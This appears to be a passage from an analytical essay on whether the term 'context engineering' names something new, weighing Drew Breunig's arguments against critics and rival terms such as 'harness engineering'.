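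By August 2026, Breunig had conceded more. In *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, Breunig (2026) wrote that before Anthropic released Claude Fable, "it felt silly to waste *too* much time" on coding harnesses or context strategies, because a new model would soon arrive at the same price or less and "paper over most of your problems". He compared this to the decades when programmers could leave slow code alone because faster processors kept coming.

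In his view, Fable's price ended that. The model was "incredible", but it cost so much that developers began to consider which work needed it. GLM 5.2, which came out the same week, cost about a ninth as much and was more than sufficient for most routine coding, "*especially* when provided with great context". Breunig often works out a design with Fable and then hands a written brief to GLM. In June 2025, he had argued that managing the context would prevent failures that a bigger window wouldn't fix. He now argues that it also lets a cheaper model do the work of an expensive one, though he gives no figures for how much of the gap between them good context closes.

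One objection is that prices fall. Leng and colleagues noted in 2024 that the price of a million input tokens had dropped within a year from $30 for GPT-4 to $2.50 for GPT-4o. Breunig answers this objection by saying that the same savings will lower the price of the cheaper models too.

PostHog's experience suggests that better models may change the work of context engineering before they make it unnecessary. Its installation agent used to follow a script that pointed to a repository's top folder, so it often chose the wrong project in repositories that held several. Newer models can work out the structure themselves, so PostHog now follows the model's recommendation in unsupervised runs. According to PostHog, Anthropic has removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the same reason. PostHog still has to find out which instructions have become harmful, which it does partly by running its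 agent on about 40 sample applications and grading the results.

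## Does the new name add anything?

Breunig answered the sceptics in late July 2025, in a talk at a LangChain event. He had one day to prepare and assumed that nobody there needed another summary of how contexts fail. He argued instead that "context engineering" was here to stay, and that having the term would speed up the work. In Breunig's write-up, the argument has roughly four steps:

1. Developers had been drifting away from chatbot prompting, separately but at the same time. The big model companies spent most of 2024 competing over the size of context windows. The people building on those models found that a huge window didn't solve their problems, so they worked out techniques of their own.
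2. Nobody can make up a successful buzzword from nothing. It has to name an experience that people already share.
3. Once the experience has a name, the people who have had it can recognise one another and skip the preliminaries when they talk.
4. The field therefore develops faster.

Breunig (2025) introduced his argument in *Why the Term "Context Engineering" Matters* with a quotation that he said might be his favourite. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, advised anyone who wants to know where the future is being made to "look for where language is being invented and lawyers are congregating". Brand treats new words as a sign that something is happening, but Breunig wanted them to be a cause as well. He said that language "defines reality", then made the more modest claim that the words people know put "hard limits" on the conversations they can have.

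Even the modest claim is too strong, because Google's team described the Pokémon agent's problems well without the term, and Anthropic's engineers did the same for their research system in June. But steps 3 and 4 only require that a shared name saves time, which is much more plausible.

As evidence for step 2, Breunig recalled showing a slide about the problems of natural-language prompts at a Databricks conference and seeing "a room full of nodding heads". This is decent evidence that the frustration is shared, and it also shows that people could recognise it from a slide about prompts.

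### What "prompt engineering" already covered

The critics' best argument is that "prompt engineering" was never as narrow as the new term makes it look. In January 2023, Goodside already counted selecting material as half of prompt engineering. *The Prompt Report*, a survey that Sander Schulhoff and colleagues published in 2024, covered retrieval and tool-using agents as well as how to word a request. John Berryman and Albert Ziegler's book *Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, published the same year, explained how an application gathers material, decides what to include and assembles the result. Researchers often write a language model as a probability distribution P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the output, and call all of *x* the prompt. By that usage, everything in the context window is part of the prompt, and "context engineering" seems broader only because its supporters have narrowed the older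 term to messages typed into a chatbot.

This seems largely right about how specialists use the term, but it doesn't answer Willison, who complained about how everyone else understands it. An expert definition in a 2024 textbook does little to help a developer whose manager thinks prompt engineering means typing. If Willison is right about that misunderstanding, a new name could be useful even though it describes the same work.

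Other critics thought the work needed no special name. "The new skill is programming, same as the old skill," wrote one commenter on Hacker News. Another noted that cutting down a context takes one line of code, and that having a model summarise it takes a couple more. Breunig later gave them some support in his October 2026 talk, where he added four of his remedies to a small agent by changing about 16 lines and called the result "remarkably simple". But while deleting the oldest messages takes only a line, telling whether the agent still needs them takes some knowledge of the task. People who build search engines have made similar decisions for decades, so this is a better argument that the work is difficult than that it is new.

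Another objection is that the work is still trial and error. Chase defined context engineering as supplying the right information and tools in the right format. If "right" means whatever makes the model succeed, the definition gives no guidance, and developers have to test what works. Experiments such as Chroma's and Laban and Hayashi's give some guidance in advance by showing that decoys and piecemeal instructions tend to hurt performance. But prompt optimisers also replace guesswork with measurement. Careful testing may therefore justify the word "engineering" in both terms, but it doesn't help anyone choose between "prompt" and "context".

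The name is also useful for marketing. LangChain, which hosted the talk, sells tools for context engineering. Breunig had an interest too, because he had been talking to O'Reilly about a book since June. When the publisher asked how it could know that the subject wouldn't be obsolete in a few weeks, he answered, as he recalled in October 2026, "I don't know, but I'm optimistic". That is much less confident than "here to stay".

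One of the Hacker News critics saw no strong foundation for the term but expected it to stick anyway, because Lütke and Karpathy had so many followers. The critic compared it to "founder mode", a startup phrase they remembered lasting about three months. This explanation attributes a buzzword's success to fame, while step 2 of Breunig's attributes it to shared experience.

### Where the two sides agree

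Breunig joined the same thread and conceded that the techniques were not new. He wrote that while researching his posts he was "struck by how many of these techniques came from the pre-ChatGPT era". In the talk he said that the posts "merely organized" ideas from research papers, and that everyone present had been working in a field that "just didn't have a name". Showing that the practice is old therefore confirms step 1, and a critic who wants to disagree with Breunig has to deny that the name changes anything.

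Chris von Csefalvay, a long-standing sceptic of prompt engineering, made nearly the opposite complaint in *The Snowmobile Symptom* (2025). He thought that context engineering works well and that current models need it, but he called its existence a "confession" that agents can't find and share information for themselves. He borrowed an image from the US Air Force strategist John Boyd, who imagined building a snowmobile from a skier's skis, a bicycle's handlebars and a tank's treads. Von Csefalvay argued that people still have to collect the parts for an agent, although the promise was that agents would do most of the assembly. He wanted developers to build shared spaces where agents could discover tools and negotiate trust, and he worried that perfecting context engineering would take time away from that.

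Von Csefalvay's worry only makes sense if the label can direct people's effort. He and Breunig agree that it can, but they disagree about whether that effort is well directed. Whether agents will ever stop needing context engineering is a separate question, and von Csefalvay didn't say when they might.

### Testing the claim that names matter

As his only quantitative evidence, Breunig said that searches for "context engineering" had reached over a quarter of the volume for "prompt engineering" within a month. He contrasted this "sustained, upward trajectory" with that of a marketing buzzword, which would "spike and fall".

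A month is too short to tell a spike from a lasting rise, because both start the same way. The figure is also a ratio, so it would go up if searches for "prompt engineering" went down. And people search for phrases they have just heard and don't understand, so Karpathy's post would have led to searches whether or not the phrase named anything they had experienced. A comparison from a year later would have been much more informative, but Breunig's October 2026 talk on the state of the field doesn't include one.

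The term has at least outlived the Hacker News commenter who called it "a month-long skill". At QCon London in 2026, a conference for software developers, Sadogursky and Debois (2026), in *The Right 300 Tokens Beat 100k Noisy Ones*, used it for their advice on coding agents. Publishers have also invested in it:

| Book | Publisher | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| *Context Engineering for Multi-Agent Systems* | Packt | Dated November 2025 |
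| *Context Engineering* | Manning | Early access from June 2026; full publication estimated for November 2026 |
| *The Context Engineering Handbook* | O'Reilly | In early release; Breunig said in October 2026 that it was "coming out in a bit" |

Breunig is editing the *Handbook* with a team of contributors. In *A New Book, Events, an Explainer, & More!*, he described it as loosely based on his two posts about failures and fixes. The book will have no code examples or step-by-step tutorials, because he wants readers to understand why contexts fail and reason about the remedies. Mike Taylor, who co-wrote an earlier O'Reilly book on prompt engineering, has also moved on to a book about context engineering.

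Books mostly show what publishers expect to sell, but Boni García also explains how he came to write the Manning book. In Manning's welcome page for it, he writes that Lütke's post inspired him to try to understand and define the discipline, and that he has been working on the book since. Whoever coined the term, his account is good evidence that a short post by a well-known executive led him to spend a year or so organising a subject. That is something like step 3, though it doesn't show whether anyone's agents improved.

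Breunig's own experience in June 2025 comes closer to an experiment, because "How Long Contexts Fail" drew readers only after Karpathy's endorsement. The post hadn't changed, but people now had a phrase to search for. They also had a recommendation from one of the most widely read people in the field, so the episode fits the fame explanation at least as well as Breunig's. Horthy had used the phrase in April without a comparable response, which suggests that the phrase alone wasn't enough.

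Breunig also pointed out that others, including Lance Martin, a speaker at the same LangChain event, quickly applied his vocabulary to their own problems. Some of it has lasted. Splunk's *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Production* presents his four failures as patterns that everyone building agents will eventually meet, and tells readers to look for them in their logs. Other terms were replaced. By October 2026 he was introducing "context summarization" as the thing "everyone knows as compaction", and in his newsletter he used Chroma's "context rot" himself. Developers seem to keep the words they find useful and drop the rest, whoever proposed them, which mildly supports his theory but tells us less about speed.

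Two later cases bear on whether a field needs a shared name to advance. In October 2026 Breunig coined "context inertia" for an agent that keeps pursuing an idea despite evidence that it should stop. Breunig (2026) reports that four teams had described the problem within ten days and reached the same fix: throw away the running conversation and keep the work. Anthropic's version, Memento, stops an agent at a fixed time, has it write a short note, and gives the note and the files to a fresh agent. A team led by Shangyin Tan at Berkeley found that stalled agents improved their best score by 4.5% to 9.2% over the next 30 attempts if they could forget, and by less than 2% if they couldn't.

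This is a good example of step 1, and also of four groups solving a problem before it had a common name. An established name might have spared some of them the work, but they published so close together that they probably had little chance to learn from one another anyway.

The other case is "compound AI", which means combining several models and processing steps in one system. Researchers at Berkeley published a position paper under that name in early 2024. Nearly two years later, Breunig told Chroma that agent builders were "only just now starting to think about it", while data engineers had been refining the techniques "quietly at their own conferences". He attributed the delay to incentives. Someone processing a terabyte of documents has to care about cost and reliability from the start, whereas someone building an agent is glad if it works at all and worries about cost once it has users.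 If he is right, the techniques spread when people needed them rather than when the name appeared. Breunig cofounded a company that works on compound AI, so he had no reason to play down the name's influence.

On this evidence, a name can help people find existing work and each other. The claim that it makes a whole field move faster is plausible, but Breunig offers no measurements to support it.

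### Harness engineering and other rivals

If "context engineering" succeeded because it named a shared experience, another term could replace it in the same way. In November 2025 Matt Webb proposed "context plumbing". Willison (2025) quoted Webb's explanation that context appears in scattered places, as emails arrive or documents change, and that somebody has to move it to where the model runs.

"Harness engineering" has been a much more serious competitor. freeCodeCamp traces the term to an OpenAI post about a five-month experiment in which coding agents wrote roughly a million lines of a product. Kim (2026) had a familiar reaction in *You've Been Doing Harness Engineering All Along*, recalling that heavy users had saved project notes in text files before anyone standardised them as AGENTS.md. He said the same thing had now happened to him on a bigger scale with harness engineering.

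Writers soon took up the newer term, "harness engineering". Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, used it for an overview of research on AI systems that help to improve themselves. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, used it for the tools, context, memory and control loops that make an agent reliable. He audited 246 code repositories and read 57 publications, and found almost no proper measurements. The exception was a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, where the success rate ranged from 68% to 88%, or from 17 to 22 successes with one attempt per task.

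The talk *prompts to pipelines v3* describes prompt, context and harness engineering as three eras, and says each new era kept the previous one's tools but "demoted them from strategy to hygiene". Breunig describes the same three stages but doesn't treat the earlier tools as demoted, since he holds that the job has stayed the same.

His earlier writing on harnesses makes that hard to accept entirely. In August, *Harnesses are Situated Agents* (Breunig, 2026) listed eight layers that a harness can manage. From inner to outer, they are the current session, the machine the agent works on, the project, the user's preferences, packaged skills, the team, the organisation's policies and the choice of model. The outer layers serve more people and change less often. By managing these layers, he wrote, a harness controls what enters the context, how the agent's loop proceeds and what the software keeps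 for later. Only controlling what enters the context is context engineering in the ordinary sense. A company policy that blocks an agent from deleting a database, for example, can work without the model reading it.

So harness engineering includes context engineering and much more. In June 2025, Karpathy had similarly placed context engineering inside a thick layer of other software. Breunig seems comfortable with a broad view of the job. When Ben Lorica interviewed him for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, the two agreed that systems engineering is underrated. Critics who think the field has been coining words for ordinary engineering would welcome that term, which is an old name for making many parts work together.

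The new term hasn't replaced the old one so far. Chase (2026) still used "context engineering" in the headline *New context engineering challenges in late 2026* on 2 November, but the page's summary referred to "the biggest harness engineering challenges". This suggests that Breunig's term may survive, but with a less precise meaning.

### The test he applies to "AGI"

Breunig dislikes the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because it means everything and nothing. It is fair to ask whether "context engineering" has the same problem. When the conference-video site Conffab posted Breunig's July talk, it noted in its introduction that "vibe coding", another phrase Karpathy popularized, had become "almost meaningless in its imprecision" within months.

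A term passes this test if people can agree on things it leaves out. The published definitions of context engineering agree on the core meaning. Tim O'Reilly, writing for O’Reilly, calls it the art of "shaping what a model sees" so that it does what the user wants. Anthropic describes it as the question of which configuration of context is most likely to produce the desired behaviour. Both definitions leave out retraining the model, and neither obviously covers testing the finished product, designing its screens or running its tools safely. By contrast, people who talk about AGI have trouble agreeing even on whether it already exists.

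The term's limits are much less clear. "Context" used to mean whatever was in the window, and some programmers complain that it now includes stored memories, company documents and anything else an application might look up. Breunig's own use of the term also varies. His six remedies include choosing tools and giving subtasks their own contexts, yet he told Chroma in December 2025 that compaction was the only part of the agent frameworks he had tried that arguably involved context engineering.

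"Context engineering" still passes the test for now, though less clearly than in 2025. "Harness" already does worse. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, observed that it had come to mean everything in an agent except the model. She called this "a very wide definition" and narrowed it to coding agents before using it. Even then she needed two harnesses, an inner one for the people who build the agent and an outer one for the people who use it. Someone objected to her that "harness" doesn't suit the inner one, because a dog's harness goes on the outside.
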